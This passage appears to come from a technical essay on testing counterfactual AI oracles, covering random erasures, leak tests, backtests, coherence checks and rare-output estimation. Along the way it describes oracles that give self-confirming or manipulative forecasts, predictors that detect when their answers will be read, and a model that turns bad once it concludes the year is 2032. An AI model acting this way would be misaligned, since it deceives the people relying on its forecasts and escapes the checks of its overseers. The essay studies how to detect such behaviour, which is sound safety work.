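But its accuracy depends entirely on L, which has to predict the effect of a blank screen without any examples in the record. In the profit example, L might learn the rule 2 + 0.8 × o from forecasts between 5 and 10 million. If the software stores a blank as zero, the simulated profit is 2 million. If it replaces a missing number with a typical forecast of 7 million, the simulated profit is 7.6 million. The correct figure is 6 million, and the oracle's answer would depend on how a programmer chose to store a blank.

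Holtman calls a learning system reasonable if L eventually approximates the real world well enough, for example by reaching a minimum score on a benchmark. But a benchmark drawn from the same record wouldn't contain any blank screens either. Holtman acknowledges this problem and describes two ways around it. One is Armstrong's original method, which Holtman treats as a special kind of exploration (occasionally taking random actions to learn what they do).

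The other uses episodes in which people asked about something else. An answer about the price of wheat gives investors no information about the company, and neither does a blank screen. When people ask about one of the toy companies, the other 25 earn their undisturbed profits. Two questions about different companies would therefore reveal the undisturbed profits of all 26, whereas learning them from erasures took about 100 erasures.

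People tend to ask about real companies they are worried about, so the companies nobody asks about aren't a fair comparison, and a forecast for one company may affect its competitors. Unlike investors who never asked, investors who asked and got nothing have to cope with a missing answer or wonder whether the system has failed. Other questions can therefore help L learn how the economy behaves without a particular forecast, but they contain no information about how people react to asking for a forecast and not getting one.

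When an erasure is only imagined, the builder can choose its circumstances. Holtman suggests editing the starting state of planning worlds whose contents designers can read, for instance by adding a barrier around the AI's hardware. A builder could similarly give the simulated people a month's notice that the screen will be blank, so that nobody suspects an attack. The answer would then describe a calmer world than the one that follows a real one-in-a-million erasure, and probably one closer to the reader's own. L would still have to predict accurately how people behave after such a notice.

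### What a few real erasures add

Erasures are most valuable when a predictor is already accurate in almost every other respect. Suppose a model trained on history correctly predicts how companies differ, but its forecasts are too high by the same amount, δ, in every erased episode. After n erasures, its average error estimates this offset with a standard error of 2/√n million. Subtracting the average error improves the forecasts if 4/n is less than δ². An offset of 1 million is worth correcting after more than 4 erasures, and an offset of half a million after more than 16.

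The builder doesn't know δ in advance, so it is safer to subtract only part of the average error. If offsets of about τ million seem plausible beforehand, the standard formula for combining a prior guess with noisy data gives the fraction

τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

With τ = 1, the builder subtracts a fifth of the error after one erasure, half after four and about 70% after ten. But if the offset differs between small banks and large manufacturers, each type needs its own correction, and ten erasures provide little data for each.

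A builder can also combine a single erasure with read episodes to infer every toy company's undisturbed profit, b. With randomised predictions, the builder can learn from read episodes what each company would earn after a prediction of zero, which is 0.7b. For the company with b = 6, that is 4.2. If one erasure then shows that this company earns 6 when no prediction is read, the ratio is 0.7, and the builder can divide the other 25 figures by 0.7 to get those companies' undisturbed profits. One erasure thus replaces about 100, provided that the ratio is the same for every company and profits have no noise. With a standard deviation of 2, the erased profit could easily come out at 4 or 8, and the inferred ratio at 1.05 or 0.53.

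For a model trained on history, erasures during deployment are the first examples that distinguish between the predictors it might have become. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that training on hidden answers could produce a different result than training on history, because people would normally have read these answers. A predictor that has shifted to the self-confirming forecast of 10 million scores worse in erased episodes than one that still answers 6 million, so erasures push training towards the intended predictor. In Holtman's design, a real erasure would add a blank screen to the record, so L would no longer have to infer the effect of a blank screen from other kinds of text.

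Builders can sometimes label a question before it resolves. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests using a prediction market's later probability as a provisional label. A question about next year could then have a label within weeks. After an erasure, the oracle's answer can't influence the market's prices because the traders haven't seen it either. The predictor would be learning the market's opinion, so the builder should replace the label once the real outcome is known.

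A correction estimated from a few erasures applies only to the erasure rate at which they happened. If operators measured the offset during a trial with frequent erasures and then lowered the rate, they would have to measure it again using the few erasures that still occurred.

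## Testing a predictor with few erasures

Operators who get one erasure every few months have too few to split between testing and training. Because the machine stores each answer before its label exists, the same label can first test that answer and then train the predictor.

### Test first, then train

When an erased question resolves, the program scores the stored answer and adds the score to a test record, with the date, the type of question, the erasure rate and the version of the predictor. The training program updates the predictor only after this score is recorded. Researchers who work on data streams call this order test-then-train, or prequential evaluation.

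The program must not ask the predictor again before scoring, because other labels or news may have changed its answer. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) distinguishes a model's initial prediction from those it makes later, before the label arrives. An oracle should be scored on its initial prediction, since that is the one readers would have received.

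*Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes the same sequence for learners with a limited budget for labels: predict, decide whether to request the label, then update. But such a learner may choose which cases are labelled, so its errors on those cases may not be representative of its errors in general. The erasure draw avoids this problem. *Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) studied a version in which each example joins the training data after it is used as a test, and found the resulting error estimate to be in many ways as good as one from a separate test set.

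The method's weakness is that the record covers a series of predictors, while the operators want to know about the latest one. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) calls the estimate pessimistic because the errors of an untrained model stay in the average. An estimate that is too optimistic is more dangerous, and the average can produce one when the predictor gets worse. Suppose the predictor in the profit example has an average squared error of 4 over 200 erasures, then moves to the self-confirming forecast of 10 million and averages 20 over the next ten. The overall average rises only to 4.8.

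Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, defend test-then-train scores provided that old results are dropped, for example by averaging only a recent window. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses a window of 1,000 data points and empties it after every change in the data. At an erasure rate of 0.1% and ten questions a day, collecting 1,000 labels would take 274 years. Operators will have to use windows of ten or twenty labels, and the average squared error of ten profit forecasts has a standard error of about 1.8 even when nothing has changed. A window of ten can reveal a jump in that average from 4 to 20 but probably not one from 4 to 6. Operators won't know when most changes happened, but they do know when they installed a new version or changed the erasure rate, and should start a new window each time.

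A frozen copy of the predictor can also run beside the one that keeps learning. Both store an answer before the draw, and each erasure hides both answers and allows both to be scored. Because the frozen copy doesn't change, its scores all describe the same predictor. Haug and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme with several copies, in which each label is used to test one randomly chosen copy and train the others. Unlike a plain test-then-train score, this scheme supports tests of statistical significance. The extra copies take more computing time but don't require more erasures.

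### How many erasures a claim needs

Suppose the operators define a gross failure in advance, say a forecast more than 8 million away from the actual profit, and see none in n erasures. If the failure rate is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Ten clean erasures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean erasures, or 3 million questions at an erasure rate of 1 in 10,000. One failure among those 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and the operators would then need about 470 erasures in total, with no further failures, to lower it to 1%.

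Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect look more frequent than it is, so the true rate may be lower than the 26% bound that ten erasures produce. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that, when investigators report zero events, readers ask how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. Automatic scoring is not a thorough check of an oracle, because it measures only the distance between the answer and the outcome, so an accurate forecast accompanied by a paragraph of manipulative advice would pass.

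Testing for failures that are visible in the answer itself doesn't require erasures. Before the draw, a program can check every answer for a forecast of zero, so n is the number of questions. Three million answers without a zero forecast bound the rate of that failure at one in a million. These checks only cover failures that somebody thought to look for.

If the predictor changes between erasures, the 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate of all the versions tested. A new version that fails 5% of the time and was used for only the last 30 of 300 erasures has a 21% chance of showing no failures.

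Comparing two predictors takes a different formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives one for language models, which in its simplest form is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · σ_D² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference in average score that the operators want to detect, and σ_D is the standard deviation of the difference between the two predictors' scores on the same question. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80% (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ), the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With δ = 0.01 and σ_D = 0.1,

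n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.1² / 0.01² = 784

| Goal | Erasures | Questions at 1% | Questions at 0.1% | Questions at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Score difference of 0.05 | 32 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Score difference of 0.01 | 784 | 78,400 | 784,000 | 7.84 million |

(The first two rows assume that no failure occurs.)

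The figure of 784 depends on pairing, where both predictors are scored on each erasure. If the operators test the two on separate erasures and each predictor's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, they need about 14,100 erasures for each predictor. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparison because it reduces noise without a drawback. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared language models on shared questions and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions required by a factor of 2.15. He also warns that people can easily get about half the correct number when they adapt an unpaired result from three common sample-size tools and formulas to paired data.

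A language model may give a different probability each time it answers the same question. Miller suggests sampling several answers and averaging their scores. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. For an oracle, this is an easy way to learn more from each erasure, provided that the machine stores all the answers before the draw and hides them all afterwards.

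These numbers also assume that the operators fix n in advance and check the result only once. When labels are this scarce, people will check after every one and be tempted to stop as soon as the result seems significant. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, offer a confidence sequence, a running interval for the average score difference that holds at all times simultaneously. It requires bounded scores, so the operators would have to cap squared errors in profits. But it assumes nothing about how the world or the forecasters change, so it suits predictors that keep learning. Choe and Ramdas used it to compare the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better on average, but the interval showed this only after about 10,000 games.

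On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that allowing for continuous monitoring multiplied the required number by about 2.15. The same factor would raise a requirement of 784 erasures to almost 1,700.

### What a good average hides

Suppose 300 erasures pass without a gross failure, and 5% of them concerned small banks in a crisis. The bound for all questions together is 1%, but the bound for small banks is 18% because it is based on only 15 erasures. Lowering the small-bank bound to 1% would take about 6,000 erasures in total.

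An average can also underweight urgent questions if the operators erase them less often. In the earlier case, the erasure rate is 1% for 9,000 routine questions and 0.1% for 1,000 urgent ones. If the average squared error is 4 for routine questions and 24 for urgent ones, the true average is 6, but the plain average over the 90 routine labels and one urgent label is about 4.2. Inverse-probability weights correct this on average, though here the correction depends on a single label.

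An average can also be out of date or come from a trial period with a different erasure rate, so every score needs its date and erasure rate beside it.

A breakdown by type would look like this for an invented record of 100 erasures. Each error is the forecast minus the profit, in millions, and the errors within each type have a standard deviation of 2 million.

| Type of company | Erasures | Average error | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for three types |
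|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturers | 80 | +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Retailers | 15 | −0.3 | −1.4 to 0.8 | −1.7 to 1.1 |
| Small banks | 5 | +3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 6.5 |

The average error over all 100 is small, at less than 0.2 million. But with only five erasures for small banks, we can't tell whether their forecasts are about right or too high by more than a typical company's entire profit. The intervals assume roughly bell-shaped errors and use the t distribution, which widens them when the standard deviation comes from only a few labels. A type with no erasures also belongs in the table, marked "untested".

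The intervals in the last column are wider because someone who checks many types is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. With ten types and independent errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses the true value. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the types. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing language models that applies less conservative corrections to every comparison, so users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report. The operators should also define the types before they see any scores.

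If one erasure covers several questions, their errors may be correlated, so the operators should treat the erasure as the unit of analysis. *evalci* does this by resampling whole groups of related questions when it calculates an interval. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. In an example from Kotawala, two language models differed by 6.6 percentage points on a test with 14 subjects. He calculated that 432 questions were enough to detect this difference if all questions were treated as independent. But the difference came mainly from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contained.

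### Checking the coin for leaks

One important test, which needs no labels, compares the predictor's answers in erased and read episodes. The guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* implies that the two sets of answers should have the same distribution. If they differ systematically, information about the draw is leaking to the predictor, or something else is wrong with the procedure.

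The program can carry out the test as follows:

1. It calculates the average answer in erased episodes and in read ones, and takes the difference.
2. It picks the same number of episodes at random from the whole record, pretends that these were the erased ones, and calculates the difference again.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the pretended difference is at least as large as the real one.
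4. It reports only that share, so the erased answers stay sealed.

A share below 5% is a reason to investigate, although one sound system in twenty will also fall below it. If erasure rates vary between questions, the program should shuffle only among questions with the same rate. Otherwise a difference between routine and urgent questions will look like a leak. The operators can run the same comparison on the questions themselves, which may show that somebody has been exempting some from the draw.

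A few erasures are enough to detect a large leak. Suppose a predictor's answers for different companies have a standard deviation of 3 million. If it predicts the draw and answers 6 million on average before an erasure and 10 million before a reading, the difference of 4 million is more than four times its standard error after ten erasures. A shift of 0.3 million, a tenth of the standard deviation, would take about 784 erasures to detect with the same error rates as before. Comparing each answer with the usual answer for similar companies removes some of the spread, so fewer erasures are needed.

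Passing the test doesn't prove there is no leak. A predictor that foresees the draw could give a harmful answer in one read episode out of 100,000 and barely move the average. It could change the wording of its answers but not the numbers, which are all the program compares. It could also have access to the draw but not use it yet.

The test also misses leaks in the other direction, where people see an answer that was supposed to stay hidden. This happens after the predictor has answered, so it affects the label but not the answer. Operators who add a small random amount to every answer can look for these leaks by checking whether that amount is correlated with the label, since it can't be in truly erased episodes. In the profit example, with a random amount of standard deviation 1 million, about 49 erasures would usually be enough to show that investors were seeing every "erased" forecast.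 If they saw only one in ten, it would take about 4,900.

### Errors in read episodes

Judging the predictor by its error in read episodes would reward the wrong predictor, such as one that bankrupts the company in the profit example. It would also penalise the network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained, which kept a large error in read episodes while doing its job perfectly. Operators will still want to use read episodes because, at an erasure rate of 0.1%, there are about a thousand of them for every erased one.

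Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the risk score is higher. A score of 30% may prove exactly right, because it leads to mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. If a score of 50% leads to full treatment, it will appear wrong by 40 percentage points, but it matches the untreated risk, and the patient is better off.

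Testing only on read episodes in which people seem to have ignored the answer doesn't help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rule out the equivalent shortcut in medicine, updating a score using only patients who were scored but not treated. Doctors often leave patients untreated because the score was low, and investors may ignore a forecast because they know something about the company.

Errors in read episodes can still alert the operators to a change. If they suddenly double, something has changed in the economy, in how people react to forecasts or in the predictor, and the operators can investigate long before the next erasure. But these errors won't reveal a change if people have only become worse at coping without a forecast, because in read episodes people always have one.

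## Whether predictions about worlds that never happen can be checked

Each answer is either read or erased, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same question. But answers are erased at random, regardless of the question, so the erased cases give the operators a comparison group. The outcomes in those cases show how accurate the predictor is on average.

Even unlimited erasures wouldn't show what a published forecast did to one particular company. Suppose half the companies earn 4 million without a forecast and half earn 8 million, while after a forecast half earn 4.8 million and half earn 8.8 million. The forecast may have added 0.8 million to every company, or it may have raised the weak companies from 4 to 8.8 million and lowered the strong ones from 8 to 4.8 million. Both possibilities produce the same distribution of earnings with and without a forecast. This doesn't affect the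 scoring of a counterfactual oracle, which only has to predict the outcome when its forecast is erased.

If the erasure rate is zero, there is no comparison group. Episodes in which the prediction was read can't replace it without further assumptions, and a predictor with the right incentive may still be wrong, so the operators need some other check.

### Two views of the missing check

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that because nobody outside the oracle can verify counterfactual outcomes, training may push it towards a picture of the counterfactual world that is less accurate but easier to predict.

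How serious this is depends on where the score comes from. After a real erasure, the score comes from the real company, so a predictor that imagines an unrealistically tidy world scores worse. The danger is greater if the predictor's own simulation supplies the outcome. In an accurate simulation of the profit example, profits have a standard deviation of 2 million, so even the best answer has an expected squared error of 4, with profits measured in millions. If every simulated company earned exactly 6 million, the best answer would have no error, and a training process that could adjust the simulation to improve the score would move it towards that uniform result. Holtman's design avoids this because it uses the score only to choose an answer, not to fit the simulation.

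Christiano is more hopeful. In his proposal on Arbital, the rare consultations give the predictor "a concrete experiment" to predict. A predictor that can handle more extreme counterfactuals might not need these consultations. Its operators could ask what Bob would say if they had trained him as an overseer, even if nobody ever trains him. But Christiano makes the conservative assumption that good predictions require setting up the experiment.

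These views are compatible, since one concerns what a strong predictor could do and the other what training might produce. But an operator with no erasures can't observe which kind of predictor they have, and has to judge it by its performance on things they can observe. The disagreement is about how much the operator can infer from that performance.

### Silences nobody planned

Operators who never deliberately withhold answers still have outages. If the predictor stored its answer beforehand, they can compare that answer with what happened while people couldn't see it. These outages involve real people and companies, but they are more common in a crisis, which biases the comparison.

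Suppose 5% of questions come up during a crisis, and companies whose forecasts are lost in an outage earn an average of 2.2 million in a crisis and 6.2 million at other times. The overall average is 6 million. If half of all outages happen during crises, companies earn only 4.2 million on average after an outage, so the answer of an oracle that always says 6 million looks 1.8 million too high. Operators who know which outages happened in a crisis can recover the 6 million figure by averaging the two groups separately and weighting them by 5% and 95%. This corrects only for recorded differences. If outages also tend to hit companies with old computer systems and nobody records this, the resulting error remains.

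Outages also violate Christiano's condition that the predictor can't predict the draw that decides whether its answer is withheld. It might detect a slow network, or have data about an approaching storm, and answer differently. If long answers sometimes crash the server, the predictor also has some control over when people don't receive its answers.

A few outages can still refute a bold prediction. Suppose the prediction is that any company will fold if its forecast fails to arrive, but five companies each survive an outage. The outages coincided with crises, which make companies more likely to fold, so the prediction failed even though the test was biased in its favour. Confirming a prediction is harder. If profits after five outages are close to the forecasts, the predictor may be accurate, or the effect of a crisis may have cancelled out one of its mistakes.

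### Worlds that can run twice

Researchers can return a simulation to the same moment and continue it without the forecast. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a US intelligence research programme on statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Analysts rely on such statements when they conclude, after a failure, that another method would have prevented it. Because nobody can rerun real history, IARPA tested methods for making these judgements by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. In its summary, IARPA credits the programme with helping analysts answer such questions correctly but gives no accuracy figures. The summary is therefore better evidence that researchers can score counterfactual forecasts this way than that anyone became good at making them.

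A recent benchmark does the same for language models. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60 and predicts things like the size of a treasury at some point between turns 90 and 270. For a question about an intervention, the program works as follows:

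1. It copies the saved game at turn 60.
2. It changes one thing in the copy, for instance by switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.
3. It plays the changed game forward.
4. It scores the forecast against what happens in that branch.

Nine language models forecast the same targets with and without the intervention in the question. Lee and colleagues report an average gain from the intervention for every model, between 0.013 and 0.062. They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed almost the same (0.165 against 0.169), so the wording of a condition alone doesn't seem to explain the models' response. They describe these results as demonstrations, not a fully powered benchmark.

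An oracle's builder could adapt the method by showing simulated investors a forecast in one copy of the simulation and a blank screen in the other. If profit had a standard deviation of 2 million across runs, the difference in average profit after 100 runs of each copy would have a standard error of about 0.28 million. Both copies could start from the same company, which would let the builder compare that company's results with and without the forecast. Real erasures can't provide that comparison.

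The result is hard to extend to real investors. Across 30 models, scores on ordinary Freeciv questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on a benchmark of real events. That suggests some common skill, but the correlation covers only forecasts without interventions. Calculating it for forecasts with interventions would require real outcomes from worlds that didn't happen.

Freeciv's civilisations also follow fixed rules, and they don't read forecasts or react when one is missing. Lee and colleagues suggest adding social simulators in which AI agents respond to one another. A good result there would show that the oracle understands how those agents respond when a forecast is withheld, but people may respond differently. A bad result would be more informative, because an oracle that can't work out what follows a withheld forecast in a simple market whose rules it has read probably can't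 do so in a complicated one.

### Tests on the past

A backtest asks a model to forecast events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. It provides thousands of outcomes at once, but information about those outcomes can leak into the forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a backtest question from the fact that the question can already be graded. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not be confirmed before then. Paleka and colleagues found that, for related reasons, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in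 another required little or no forecasting.

Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic. The pages may well be old, but today's search rankings reflect which old pages later turned out to matter.

Researchers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions because they knew more about the period close to their training. An auditor would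 normally take this difference as a sign of leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that more data from the same backtest can't solve the problem. If a model's average Brier score on old questions is 0.15, its score without the leak could be anything from 0.15 to the maximum of 1, unless the auditor makes some assumption about that score. Even a partial leak can have a large effect. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09. Complete memorisation would reduce the error to 0, so the partial leak produces three quarters of that improvement.

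The auditor needs an outside reference. They can look for a sudden jump in error exactly where the training data end, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They can also use a second model that can't have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in the same way. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison. For an oracle, erasures provide the outside reference.

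A backtest without leaks is a demanding test of how well a predictor understands companies and markets, and a predictor that fails it is unlikely to do better on erased episodes. But a backtest can't test how well the predictor anticipates people's response to a missing forecast, because the people in the historical record never had the oracle. Paleka and colleagues regard forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the results as the gold standard. Once people rely on an oracle, its operators can only keep the forecasts from influencing the results by hiding the answers, as they do in erasures.

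### Coherence

Some forecasting mistakes can be detected without knowing the outcome. A forecaster that gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election must be wrong about at least one of them, and a trader could exploit this to make a guaranteed profit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the size of this profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. The paper applies ten checks of this kind to forecasters built from eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and compares the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that later resolved.

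The table gives some of the correlations. A high positive figure means that more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
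| The chance of A is the weighted average of its chances with and without B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of incoherence, based on hypothesis testing, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks together. Part of the correlation arises because better models are generally both more coherent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the table.

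Coherence is also easy to obtain without accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, answered them, and adjusted its answers to be consistent with each other. It became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

An oracle faces a further difficulty. The check that connects the erased world to observable events is the weighted average in the fourth row, with "the answer is erased" as B:

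P(A) = ε · P(A | erased) + (1 − ε) · P(A | read)

At an erasure rate of 0.1%, changing the probability of A after an erasure from 0 to 1 moves the left side by only 0.001. Paleka and colleagues count a forecaster as incoherent once its error is about as bad as giving 50% and 60% to opposite outcomes, so their threshold would miss a discrepancy of 0.001 in an ordinary probability. At a rate of zero, the first term disappears and the check places no limit on what the oracle predicts about erasures. Other checks still apply within the erased world. For instance, a profit above 8 million can't be more likely than one above 5 million, and an oracle that gets this wrong is unreliable whatever the truth about investors.

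### Agreement among forecasters

When an outcome will never be known, forecasters can be scored against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict other forecasters' predictions. In the first of their two studies, forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those rewarded using a proper scoring rule on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

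Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes having top forecasters predict one another's judgements about long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score objectively. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this method might work. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to settle on.

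The operators could ask several forecasters, including the oracle, what a company would earn if nobody saw the oracle's answer, and reward each for being close to the median of the others. The operators would have to keep every answer hidden until all were submitted. If the others saw the oracle's answer first, they might move towards it, and the oracle could earn its reward by influencing them, much as it can by influencing investors.

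The method doesn't reward a forecaster for knowing something the others don't. If everyone else expects 6 million and one forecaster correctly expects 4 million, an honest answer has a squared error of 4 against the median (counting in millions), while copying the others has none. AI forecasters with similar training data are especially likely to share mistakes. Their agreement therefore shows only what they jointly believe, though strong disagreement shows that at least some of them are wrong. Karger and colleagues could show that their method produced accurate forecasts because they had real outcomes to compare them with. Erased worlds have no such outcomes, so applying the result there means assuming that people's judgement is equally good.

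### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to study the predictor itself. An operator may worry that the oracle gives the forecast that bankrupts the company once in a hundred million questions, too rarely to find by trying questions at random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity to be estimated as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

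Here x is a random input from a specified distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a test that gives 1 if the output has some property, such as being a forecast of zero.

They compare two ways of estimating this probability with little compute. Importance sampling deliberately oversamples inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for the oversampling. If one input in a million triggers the output, the operator can sample from a different distribution in which one in ten does. If each triggering input is 100,000 times as common there as in the original distribution, it counts as only 1/100,000 of a hit. A thousand samples then contain about 100 triggering inputs, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. One version of the method makes individual words or word fragments (tokens) more common if they push the model towards the output. Another takes a random walk through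 whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter in combination.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its internal activations, and estimates how often more extreme ones would occur. It doesn't need any triggering inputs. The main version splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 runs.

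Wu and Hilton tested these methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to calculate the true probabilities. Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than random sampling. The version that treats tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk version worked better on the larger ones.

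In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains why he still wants methods that use a model's internals. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. If testers can't write fake news articles that convince it, importance sampling would not find the bad behavior, but examining the model's internals might still reveal the part that checks the year.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the pairing method tends to estimate too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine successive one-in-ten steps have a combined probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than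 the pairing method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. If underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could score better. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems better suited to a forecast that could bankrupt a company, since an estimate of zero might persuade the operators that there is nothing to worry about.

These experiments used inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, unlike the tokens in real questions. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that activation extrapolation could already be applied to inputs written by another model.

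However well they work, all these methods estimate what the model would output, not whether that output would be correct. The test C uses only the output, so it can check whether the forecast is zero but not whether it is wrong about the erased world, which depends on a profit nobody observes. The operators could build their own theory of investors into C, but the estimate would then be no better than the theory.

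The operators can still check whether the oracle behaves like a counterfactual one, whose answer should be the same whether or not the question indicates that people will read it. They could run the model twice on each question, with and without a note that the draw came out "read", and estimate how often the answer changes by more than a million. Frequent changes would show that the oracle isn't answering the intended question. Even if the answer never changes, the oracle's prediction about the erased world could still be wrong.

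### Calm investors or alarmed ones

These checks can be compared using two predictors for the profit example that disagree only about what happens when the forecast is erased. If investors read a forecast of 6 million, both correctly expect an average profit of 6.8 million. If the forecast is erased, the calm predictor expects investors to behave as they did before the oracle, with an average profit of 6 million. The alarm predictor expects them to suspect an attack, which would reduce the average profit to 4 million.

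Episodes in which the answer is read can't distinguish the calm predictor from the alarm predictor, however many there are. A backtest can't either, because nobody had an oracle to lose during the period it covers, and both predictors answer 6 million for that period. Checking for coherence doesn't help, since both predictors are coherent. If profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 million, the calm predictor gives a 69% chance of a profit above 5 million after an erasure, and the alarm predictor gives 31%. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, their overall chances of such a profit are 81.58% and 81.54%.

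Reciprocal scoring would favour whichever predictor shared the other forecasters' opinion of investors. Looking inside the alarm predictor might reveal a part that responds to unexplained silence, but it wouldn't show whether investors respond that way. A laboratory market with paid participants would be a better test, since the experimenter could withhold forecasts at random and see whether people sell. But the participants would risk much less than real investors, and they wouldn't have depended on the oracle for years.

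Accidental silences are the only one of these substitutes where the real investors face a missing forecast. Announced maintenance wouldn't help, because the alarm predictor predicts no alarm when investors know the reason. So the operators wait for eight unexplained outages, four of them during crises, and find an average profit of 4.2 million. This is closer to the alarm predictor's overall prediction of 4 million than to the other predictor's 6 million, and seems to favour the alarm predictor by about 25 to 1.

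But when the earlier figures for crises are taken into account, the same eight profits favour the calm predictor by about 55 to 1. The calm predictor expects 6.2 million at ordinary times and 2.2 million in a crisis, which averages 4.2 million over these eight outages. The alarm predictor expects 2 million less in each case, for an average of 2.2 million.

Even that result depends on the operators knowing everything relevant about the outages. If an intruder caused them and chose companies that were about to lose a customer worth 2 million, the average profit would be 2.2 million, matching the alarm predictor's forecast, even if no investor panicked. A random draw can't pick companies this way. Eight real erasures would usually be enough to tell the two predictors apart. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, that would take about 8,000 questions.
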